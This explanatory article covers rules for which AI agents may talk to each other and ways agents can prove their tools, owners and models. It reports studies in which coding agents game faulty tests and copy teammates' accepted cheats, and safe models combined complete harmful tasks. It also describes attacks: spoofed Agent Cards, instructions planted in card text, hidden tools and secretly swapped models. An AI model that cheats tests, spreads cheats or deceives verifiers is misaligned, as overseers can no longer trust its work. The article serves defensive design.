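# Rules for which AI agents may communicate, based on verified capabilities and objectives

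## What is a rule about which AI agents may communicate?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and can send messages or use tools along the way. Most current agents run on a large language model. Agents increasingly send messages to one another, often across organisations. Before two agents exchange any messages, a contact rule determines whether they may communicate. The answer is yes or no, based on the circumstances of the request and verifiable facts about both agents, such as who owns them, which tools they may use and what certificates they hold.

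*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of planning a five-day trip from Beijing to New York. In one version, a travel planner works with the agents of an airline, a hotel and a weather website. The airline's agent asks the weather agent about the weather directly, so the planner can coordinate the trip without relaying every message. Questions about the weather don't need a rule, but if the agents were sharing a patient's blood results, it would matter a good deal which of them could communicate.

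Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it carries out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes closed systems, where agents cooperate on a task their designers chose, from open ones, where agents with possibly competing objectives meet in a shared environment. Contact rules are mostly for open systems, because in a closed system the developer has already decided which agents talk to each other.

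Agents in an open system differ in capability, which includes both competence (what an agent is able to do) and permission (what someone has authorised it to do, including the tools and data it may use). People easily confuse the two. Two agents running on the same model can have the same competence, while only one has permission to open patient records. An agent without permission to run code may still be able to write it and pass it to an agent that is allowed to run it.

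Agents also differ in their objectives, which may come from a principal or be the agent's own. An insurer's agent and a patient's agent could have identical models and tools and still work toward opposite outcomes in a conversation. Permissions are the easiest to write into a rule, because an administrator granted them and a record of the grant should exist. A rule usually has to rely on proxies for objectives, such as the owner's identity or a declared purpose.

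### From lists of names to attributes

The simplest way to control access is a list of names. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes problems with such lists. The owner of a file decides in advance who may open it, and nothing in the list prompts the owner to review that decision when somebody changes jobs, so users accumulate privileges over time. Lists also work poorly between organisations, since an outsider needs an entry on the other organisation's list before making a first request. They are even less practical for agents because they have to cover pairs, and a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs.

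Role-based access control replaces the names with roles, which are similar to job titles. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, describe a system in which administrators attach permissions to roles and then assign users to those roles. A hospital can define a nurse's permissions once, and each new nurse assigned to the role receives them. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, say the approach simplifies administration and lets an organisation review what each user can access.

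Roles work poorly when access depends on conditions that change. Suppose, as Hu and colleagues do, that access to medical records depends on a person's location and whether they have had recent privacy training. An administrator who can use only roles must create one for trained nurses on site, another for trained nurses off site, and so on. Every yes-or-no condition can double the count, so ten conditions could turn one job into 1,024 roles. This is known as role explosion, and Kuhn and colleagues write of thousands of separate roles in large organisations.

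Attribute-based access control computes each decision when the request arrives. An attribute is a named property with a value, such as "department: cardiology". A rule might say that all nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse practitioner then needs only the right attributes, and the rule stays the same. Hu and colleagues treat the older methods as special cases, in which an access control list checks only the attribute "identity" and a role-based system checks only "role". They consider it one of the main benefits that an owner can set a policy without knowing in advance who will request access. This is probably the most important benefit for agents from organisations that have never dealt with each other.

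*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) formally defines a rule as having four parts: conditions on the subject who asks, conditions on the object requested, conditions on the environment, and the operations the rule covers. In the paper's toy library example, a member of the science faculty may borrow a journal during open hours. The system grants a request if at least one rule fits it, and otherwise refuses.

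Attributes have drawbacks too. To find out who may reach what, somebody has to run the rule over all the possible cases, whereas a list shows it directly. Writing the rules is also hard. Finding the smallest set of rules that reproduces a given body of access decisions is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. When More and Sural asked versions of Gemini and ChatGPT to infer the rules from generated access data, the models found short, valid policies for small systems. With more subjects and objects, the models became less accurate and their policies grew longer. Newer models may well do better, but somebody still has to decide what the rules should be.

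None of this requires the requester to be human. Hu and colleagues explicitly let software make requests, provided that it acts for a person or organisation with the authority to do so, and Yang and colleagues suggest that future agent protocols could authorise access by an agent's role, task or security clearance. Schroeder de Witt has more reservations about applying the usual frameworks to agents. Most current deployments give an agent the login of a human or an existing service, so the records don't show whether the agent or its principal took an action. The frameworks were also developed around human jobs, while an agent may exist for a few minutes and work across several jurisdictions.

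### The form of a contact rule

Ordinary access control protects one side. A subject asks for an object, and the object's owner writes the policy. A conversation between agents has two sides to protect: the sender may give away something confidential, and the receiver takes in text that may carry hostile instructions. Each side therefore needs a policy about the other. There is usually also somebody with a stake in the pair as a whole, such as the operator of the network or a regulator. Putting these together gives the general form:

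allow(s, r, c) = P_s(a_r) ∧ P_r(a_s) ∧ G(a_s, a_r, c)

Here s is the sender, r is the receiver, c is the context, and a_s and a_r are the two agents' attributes. P_s(a_r) is true if the receiver's attributes meet the sender's demands, and P_r(a_s) is true if the sender's attributes meet the receiver's. G is the system-wide rule, which takes both sets of attributes and the context as inputs. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single false term blocks contact. The context corresponds to what Hu and colleagues call environment conditions (the time, the location and the current threat level). For instance, a hospital network could use a G that blocks all outside contact during a security incident and relaxes afterwards, without changing any agent's attributes.

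G is separate from P, the agent's own demands, because an agent's operator can change P but not G. The operator knows the agent's permissions and could write most of G's prohibitions into P, but may later loosen them there, whereas G holds for everyone on the network. Security engineers call rules like P discretionary access control and rules like G mandatory access control. Attributes can express both.

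The enforcement point is the program or service that applies the result of the contact rule and can block a message. Hu and colleagues separate it from the component that computes the decision, and the two may run on different machines.

### A hospital, a laboratory and an advertising broker

This example uses three invented agents. Agent H belongs to a hospital and reads patient records. Agent L belongs to a laboratory, runs code, and has a certificate for handling health data. Agent A belongs to an advertising broker, sends messages to the open internet, and has no certificate. All three have verified owners.

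H accepts only agents with the health-data certificate, L accepts any agent with a verified owner, and A accepts any agent. The system-wide rule G is false, forbidding communication, exactly when two agents' combined permissions include both reading patient records and sending to the open internet.

| Pair | First agent's demand | Second agent's demand | Combined permissions under G | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
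| H–L | Certificate: L has it | Verified owner: H has one | Read records, run code: passes | Allowed |
| H–A | Certificate: A lacks it | None | Read records, send to internet: fails | Blocked |
| L–A | Verified owner: A has one | None | Run code, send to internet: passes | Allowed |

The order within a pair doesn't matter here, because the union of two sets of permissions is the same either way. A different G could let L send to H but not the reverse.

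Two separate terms block H–A. If the broker obtained a health-data certificate, H's demand would be met, but G would still fail because A can access the internet. If A instead lost its internet permission but still had no certificate, G would pass and H's demand would fail. The broker would have to both obtain the certificate and remove A's internet permission before its agent could communicate with the hospital's.

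Missing attributes are a less obvious problem. If L does not present its certificate, H refuses contact, which is inconvenient but safe. If A does not disclose that it can send to the internet, the combined permissions look harmless and G passes. When an attribute goes unreported, a rule that requires it blocks contact, while a rule that prohibits it can let unsafe contact through. G should therefore treat every permission as present unless a trustworthy source has ruled it out, so the quality of the evidence about permissions matters at least as much as the logic of the rule.

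The reasoning behind G also appears in work on tools. Schroeder de Witt points out that a call that reads data and a call that writes data may each be allowed, even though together they amount to smuggling the data out. The proposed remedy is a permission system that evaluates sequences of calls in context, which remains an open research problem. G is much cruder. It depends only on what the pair could do, so it would also stop H from asking A for a public price list. It also covers only pairs, so information can still travel from H through L to A.

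### The cryptography underneath

A rule based on agents' attributes needs some standard cryptography to be effective. Without it, any agent could claim any attribute, and outsiders could undermine a decision to block by reading or altering the traffic.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from a message, and anyone can check that value with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A credential is a statement, signed by an issuer, that an agent has certain attributes. For example, L's certificate could state that the holder of a given public key may handle health data. L then shows that it is that holder by signing a new message with the matching private key. The issuer's signature shows who vouched for the statement, but whether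 the statement is true depends on how well the issuer checked.

Encryption hides the content of messages. With shared-key encryption, both parties use the same secret key, which works well if they can agree on it privately beforehand, but agents of organisations that have never met cannot do this. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, and only the receiver's private key can decrypt it. In practice, two agents use public-key methods to agree on a new shared key, then encrypt with that key for the rest of the session, which is the bounded exchange the rule allows them to have.

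Transport Layer Security, or TLS, combines these steps for the web. Rescorla (2026) specifies the current version in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* and describes its purpose as letting a client and a server communicate without eavesdropping, tampering or forgery. But TLS protects only one hop. If H sends a message to L through a relay, one TLS connection runs from H to the relay and another from the relay to L, so the relay can read the message. With end-to-end encryption, only H and L have the keys, and the relay passes on text it cannot read.

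An enforcement point that cannot read the traffic can still apply a contact rule, as long as it gets the agents' attributes another way. The rule's formula contains the attributes of both agents and the context, but not the text of messages, which a content filter would need.

### Agents that talk in free-form language

Conventional software mostly communicates through fixed formats. A laboratory order might have one field for a test code and another for a sample number, and a program can reject anything else. Language-model agents often write to each other in ordinary prose, where one sentence can hold a request, a patient's name and an instruction to the reader, with nothing marking where each begins or ends. Schroeder de Witt considers this flexibility essential to agents' usefulness, but also the source of new threats, including secret collusion.

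Schroeder de Witt considers secure interaction protocols for such agents an open problem. Cryptographers already have strong tools for controlling what parties reveal. A commitment scheme lets an agent fix a value now and disclose it later without being able to change it. A zero-knowledge proof demonstrates a claim without revealing the facts behind it, and secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals work out their average recovery time while each keeps its own figures private. But according to Schroeder de Witt, nobody knows how to deploy these tools for agents with free-form communication, and tool use complicates the problem further. Two agents negotiating in English generally can't specify in advance exactly which function they want to compute, as the hospitals can. Existing standards haven't solved the problem either. Agent2Agent, a protocol in which agents advertise themselves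 on "Agent Cards", specifies no enforceable limits on what agents do.

Zero trust, the policy of authenticating, authorising and encrypting every request between agents, is a partial answer. Schroeder de Witt expects it to make valuable targets harder for a compromised agent to reach, but sees no guarantee against agents that hide messages inside innocent-looking text, and no clear way yet to apply the policy efficiently to free-form conversation. Monitoring can't be the whole defence either if some hidden messages are undetectable even in principle. Schroeder de Witt therefore also wants constraints on protocols, permissions and shared resources that limit the worst possible harm even when nobody detects the bad behaviour. A contact rule is one such constraint, because the block between H and A applies whatever A would have written, without anyone having to read the message.

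## Why not let every agent talk to every other?

Letting every agent talk to every other would be simpler than any contact rule, and nobody would have to check credentials. Supporters of a rule need to show that some harms depend on which agents are connected, and that cutting those connections doesn't do more harm than it prevents. The evidence that such harms exist is fairly strong. The harm done by cutting connections varies too much between tasks for a general figure to mean much.

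### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway had cheated, which researchers call reward hacking.

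Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and let them read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

Some of that gap could come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. The experiments in which Vaid planted the records are better evidence. In those, adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for Luna. Luna's starting rate was probably high because the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working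 alone to cheat.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect of the network's overall shape was less clear. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

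Models differed greatly in how readily they copied a cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's accepted cheat was in view. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models until they cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions after ten examples from the first source, but in only 19% after ten from the second. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 17% and 12%, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% with either source. The first source hid its cheat in a file that looked like ordinary testing equipment, which may be why it was easier to pass on.

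So the risk depends on which models are paired. Testing Claude Opus 4.7 by itself would not have revealed it. A general ban on weak models would have been too broad, because most of the weaker models that received the same code hardly ever copied the cheat, though some may have been unable to.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. However, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

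### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

Two agents can also be harmful together without either one changing its behaviour. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that two models combined succeeded on 43% of a set of harmful coding tasks, while each alone succeeded on about 3% at most. Those models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, are now old. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the nearest test on recent models, all seven agents refused harmful tasks far less often when the tasks arrived in parts. This is consistent with the earlier result, though the test is not a replication.

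A contact rule would not have stopped the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied, because one user could use both models and carry text between them. The result still matters for contact rules because agents that can message each other don't need such a user. It also means that certifying agents one at a time is not enough, since two agents may each pass every test and still be unsafe together. This is why the system-wide rule G takes both agents' attributes as inputs.

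Checking agents in pairs may not be enough either, because the hospital's agent H could still reach the broker's agent A through the laboratory's agent L. A stricter G would combine the permissions of every agent in a connected group. If L is already in contact with H, a request from A would then fail, because the three together can read records and send them out.

This closes the gap but has drawbacks. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, although the rule only has to check groups that actually form. Whether H or A may talk to L now depends on which reaches L first, because that agent shuts out the other. A group's combined permissions also grow as agents join, so a strict group rule tends to split a network into small, separate groups.

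Somebody also has to know who is in the group. The hospital may not know that the laboratory's agent talks to a broker. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Wary agents and missing links

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how much security reduces cooperation between agents. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and gave one of them a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words. The researchers measured robustness as the share of simulations without an explosion, and cooperation as the share of odd but harmless requests that agents carried out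 in a separate experiment.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Passive versions taught agents to refuse, and active versions also taught them to work against the spread.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
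| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024, and some models differed sharply from them. With the active instruction, one version of GPT-4o became perfectly robust but carried out only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less robust with either instruction. But the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the "tax" in the title can be avoided at least sometimes.

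The defences made agents warier of every message but didn't cut any connections, which would have a different drawback because some messages would never arrive. The cooperation score also measures whether one agent complied with a strange request, so a team could score badly and still finish its work well.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents an idea and the aim of spreading it. The idea spread much less when they removed connections so that this agent could message only one other, which could reach the rest. However, the researchers had developed their messages in the fully connected version, and messages developed for the narrower route might have worked better.

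A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread without removing any links, which suggests that separation is sometimes unnecessary. Warnings worked less well in Vaid's experiments. When a cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after an honest teammate's warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

### What a network loses

Some tasks require agents to communicate. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment built around problems such as scheduling a meeting, where each agent holds private data and no single agent can collect it all. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) isolates the effect of a single message by changing only whether and when it arrives. Withholding or delaying a recommendation reduced violations on tasks where the message was optional. On other tasks, the receiving agent may need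 information that only the sender can look up, in which case blocking the message stops the work.

Large groups of agents also seem to need a lot of communication to agree. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), which tested groups of up to 100 agents, only fully connected groups reached consensus consistently. *CollabSim* (2026) found that limiting communication between agents reduced cooperation in most of the settings it tested.

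Restricting which agents may communicate can hurt coordination even after the restriction ends. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) found that small groups of learning agents coordinated well when they could interact with only some partners, but did poorly once the limits were lifted. Those agents had to learn what their signals meant, so the result may not apply to agents that already share a language.

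Much communication between agents is of little use, though. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave every agent in a coding team a tool for messaging any other. The two stronger model tiers did no better with it, and the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), two agents arranging one meeting exchanged over a hundred messages because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that performance levelled off at about 0.39 messages per turn, but agents with no contact had nobody to correct their errors.

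It therefore matters a lot which links are removed. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing links at random usually made answers worse, while a few well-chosen cuts preserved or improved accuracy. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that sparse links weaken the influence of useful information as well as harmful information, which is another drawback of removing links indiscriminately.

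Fewer links can even make a system less safe. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) changed how the agents were connected while keeping the model (GPT-4o) and the tasks the same. The attacker was a user who asked for something harmful. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks | Ordinary browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks | Ordinary coding tasks |
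|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Four specialists, all connected | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

On browser tasks, the fully connected team was the safest, even safer than one agent alone, but it was also the worst at ordinary browser work. Hagag and colleagues suggest it was safer because each member could see the whole request and refuse it, whereas a coordinator's specialists saw only fragments. On coding tasks, the chain was by far the most dangerous arrangement. Better safety training shrinks these differences. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however the researchers divided the roles.

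Two simulation studies reach different conclusions about how much network structure matters in large populations. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated agents settling on a shared convention. In the most uneven networks, overturning the convention took one-sixth as many stubborn agents if they occupied the best-connected positions. This result would justify stricter demands on agents with many contacts. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, simulated 10,000 agents exchanging beliefs and found that a standard measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the outcome. The results are compatible because a few stubborn agents need good positions to prevail, but rearranging the links won't help if ordinary conversation pushes every agent toward the same false belief.

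### Which harms an attribute rule could prevent

A contact rule works when the danger is visible beforehand in the agents' attributes. The clearest case is a combination of permissions, such as reading patient records and sending data to the internet. A rule could also keep agents of unknown origin away from those with valuable access. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that outsiders can usually reach only a few of an organisation's agents directly, so an idea has to spread from those agents to reach the rest. Rules could also be based on model versions, for instance to keep code written by untested models away from a model known to copy cheats. Somebody would first have to measure these weaknesses, and a company could use such a rule to shut out competitors.

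Such a rule can't address the contagion in Vaid's networks, because those agents all ran the same model with the same tools and instructions. If every agent has the same attributes, the formula for allow(s, r, c) gives the same answer for every pair in a given context, so the operator can only connect all of them or none. The cheating agents differed from the honest ones in what they had just read, and credentials don't record that.

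The context, c, helps a little, because an operator could close connections once an audit finds a cheat, but the neighbours may have seen the cheat by then. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, but most agents still cheated.

Replacing agents looks more promising. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Short sessions might therefore limit contagion that a rule about contact can't, and so might message filters. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove the approval that made the cheat so contagious.

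A contact rule could also require a mix of models, since the model version is an attribute. Agents prone to copying would then have neighbours that resist it. But Vaid's large networks contained only one model, and *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), a study of when agents choose to share information, also used groups of identical models. Neither study tested whether a resistant model would protect its neighbours.

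## How can an agent prove what it is able and permitted to do?

In the earlier example, the hospital network blocked the advertising broker's agent because that agent could send messages to the open internet. The network needed a way to learn this, and the broker had a reason to hide it. A contact rule is only as reliable as the evidence for the attributes it checks, which ranges from a self-written web page to a mathematical proof that takes half a minute to compute.

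The methods below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but they don't all prove the same thing. For example, strong evidence of who owns an agent doesn't show which tools it has.

### Agent Cards, unsigned and signed

In the Agent2Agent protocol, an operator publishes an Agent Card for each agent at a standard web address. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, the card covers who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the card as a self-describing manifest and lists fields for each skill, such as a name, a description, keywords and example prompts. These fields are all free text, and an unsigned card establishes only that somebody put that text at that address. The broker could therefore publish a card with the single skill "summarise health leaflets" and leave out that its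 agent sends email.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes two known attacks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the agent that reads them. The second attack is a problem for contact rules because an agent that reads a stranger's card has already received text from the stranger. It would be safer for the enforcement point to process the card with ordinary software and withhold the text from the agent until the rule allows contact.

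A signature protects the card against tampering. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes. The receiver puts the card into the same form before checking the signature.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved this card. As Ghumare points out, the receiver must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The card may also be false, since the broker can sign an incomplete list of skills. Different visitors may also get different cards. AG2, a framework for building agents, lets a server rewrite its card for each request and signs every copy.

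### A domain name and a public log

Agent Name Service is a draft standard that links an agent to a domain name and keeps a public record of the agent's versions. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that must send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and work out whether that agent really belongs to the supplier.

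To register an agent, the registration authority first checks that the operator controls the domain by asking it to place a given value in the domain's public records or on its website. The agent then receives two certificates, one for the domain and one for a specific version of the agent, with a name such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Finally, the authority records the registration in a public log.

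The log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The log's operator regularly publishes a signed hash computed from every entry so far, so altering an old entry would produce a mismatch others could detect. If the log also contains a hash of the agent's card, monitoring services can compare the live card with it, which makes it harder to show different cards to different visitors.

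Together these steps prove which version an operator declared for a domain and when, but not that the declared version is the one running. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. Their standard requires a new registration after every change, but an operator that doesn't re-register keeps its old certificates. The draft leaves proof of the running software to future work.

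Proving control of a domain also doesn't establish which organisation controls it. An impostor could register an agent under a look-alike domain, so the payment agent would need further evidence, such as the supplier's legal entity identifier, which is optional. The standard's bronze, silver and gold tiers describe how many checks the client ran, not how trustworthy the agent is. Agent Name Service's own page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, leaves applications to decide what a peer may do. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified*, a public registry built on the service, lets users filter agents by capability, but a verified domain doesn't prove that an agent has the capabilities listed for it.

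### Credentials from a third party

A verifiable credential adds a statement from someone other than the operator. In the usual arrangement, described in *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an issuer signs a claim, the holder stores it, and a verifier checks it against a registry of public keys and revoked credentials. The claim often refers to the holder by a decentralised identifier (DID), a name used to look up the holder's public keys without relying on one central provider.

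The laboratory's health-data certificate could take this form, with the claim attached to the DID of the laboratory's agent L. The hospital could then check that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, but it would still have to trust the issuer that the claim is true.

Some credentials only identify the person responsible for an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in China's national identity layer for agents. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity once, and a separate body, SIC, then issues a credential linking the person's decentralized identifier (DID) to each new agent's public key. Only the ministry has a record of who the person is, and only SIC has a record of their agents, so tracing an agent to a person requires both. This would help after an incident, but the credential doesn't describe what the agent can do.

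Holders can also reveal part of a credential and hide the rest. A draft posted with the IETF, the internet's main standards body, applies this to Agent Cards, letting an agent disclose different capabilities depending on who asks. Hiding fields is risky when a rule prohibits an attribute, because the broker would hide the field the hospital needs to see. The network would have to require that field, or a proof about it.

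### When an agent gains a tool

Even an honest, carefully checked credential can become false. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent certified with two tools, one for generating code and one for testing it. The agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its key and program haven't changed, so the usual checks still succeed, but anyone who relies on the certificate now wrongly believes that the agent can't browse the web.

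Zhou's remedy is to put a fingerprint of the complete set of tools into the certificate. For each tool, the issuer records an identifier, a version, a hash of its code and its permissions. The issuer sorts these records into a standard order and computes one hash over all of them:

H_cert = SHA-256(tool₁, tool₂, …, toolₙ)

The signed certificate contains the name of the agent's model and H_cert, a hash of the agent's tools computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. When the agent requests access, a gateway computes the same hash from the agent's current tools, H(t), and grants access only if H(t) = H_cert.

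The new browser changes H(t), so the certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the larger set of tools. The same happens if somebody replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version. The hash excludes the agent's conversations and memories, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

Zhou tested this on a team of five agents running on Claude models, with seven scripted attacks. The gateway detected an added tool, a tool with altered code, and an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 with a certificate that named Claude Sonnet 4. Other checks caught three attacks involving false delegation and altered logs. In the seventh, the agent had the right tools and model name but returned text the attacker had written. Zhou detected this only afterwards, by running the declared model again on the same input and comparing the answers.

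The checks raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks, so the true false-alarm rate is below about 3.3% with 95% confidence. They added 10 milliseconds to a task of about a minute. OAuth, the common standard for granting software access to accounts, caught none of the seven attacks. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the tests show that the mechanism works as intended but reveal little about how it would do against an inventive attacker.

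A full list of tools may reveal more than a company wants. Zhou also built a version in which the agent proves facts about its certificate while hiding the rest. Checking such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary certificate. A contact rule could in principle require proof that no tool on the hidden list sends data to the internet.

The fingerprint has gaps. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider can change the code without changing the hash. The gateway must also detect every tool the agent can use. If the agent has a second connection that bypasses the gateway, or if the gateway relies on the agent's own list of tools, the hash can match while the agent has more tools than the certificate covers.

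Some tools are also so general that knowing their names reveals little about what an agent can do. Zhou contrasts a file reader, whose possible effects are limited, with a tool that runs arbitrary code. The laboratory's agent L has a code-running tool, and the rule G let it communicate with the hospital because reading records and running code seemed safe together. But code can open a network connection, so L can send patient records out, just as the broker's agent could, unless its code runs in a sandbox without internet access. The certificate should therefore cover the sandbox's settings as well as the tool's name.

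### Which model is running?

A list of tools can't prevent the seventh attack, because an agent can present a valid certificate and secretly run something else. One way to check is to run the declared model again and compare the answers, but this works much better for some models than others. Zhou sent the same prompts to nine models repeatedly and measured how many characters matched between answers. Answers from the same model matched on 54% of characters on average, and answers from different models on 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched each other on 99%, but Kimi K2.5's matched on only 17%, which makes them hard to distinguish from another model's answers.

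The weakness spreads along a chain of agents. If nobody can verify the first agent's output, a check on the second agent shows only that it correctly processed what it received.

Hardware attestation doesn't require a second run. Some processors can run software in an enclave, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that can't leave the chip. A remote party compares this hash with the one it expects. If they match and the hardware maker is trustworthy, the expected software is running.

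*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tie a model to its test results even if the model's provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The enclave starts, proves what software it has loaded and publishes a new encryption key. The provider uses the key to send in the model, and the auditor uses it to send in the test. Neither can read the other's material, so the provider can't train the model on the test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement then goes into a public log.

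When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer. In the hospital example, L could show that the model reading its messages is the one that passed a test on handling health data. An unannounced update to the model would change the hash, so the check would fail. Agent Name Service can't detect such an update.

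The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compressed it for the enclave but not for the graphics processor. The accuracy figures in the table are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
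| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost 48 times as much as using the graphics processor. Most of the difference came from running the model on an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much even without an enclave, the figure the paper reports. The enclave then roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. When they wrote, however, these could not yet run one model across several processors, which ruled out the largest models.

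Researchers have also broken enclaves, for example by observing side effects of the computation. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let a receiver choose which maker to trust, but then breaking any one enclave could expose the model or the test. Zhou notes that an attested agent can still acquire new tools. The attested software would therefore have to include the gateway that controls the agent's tools.

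### Proving that a program ran

A zero-knowledge proof can let a verifier rely on mathematics instead of trusting the prover's hardware. The prover runs a program on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that outputs an answer and a proof that this exact program produced it. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing the private inputs.

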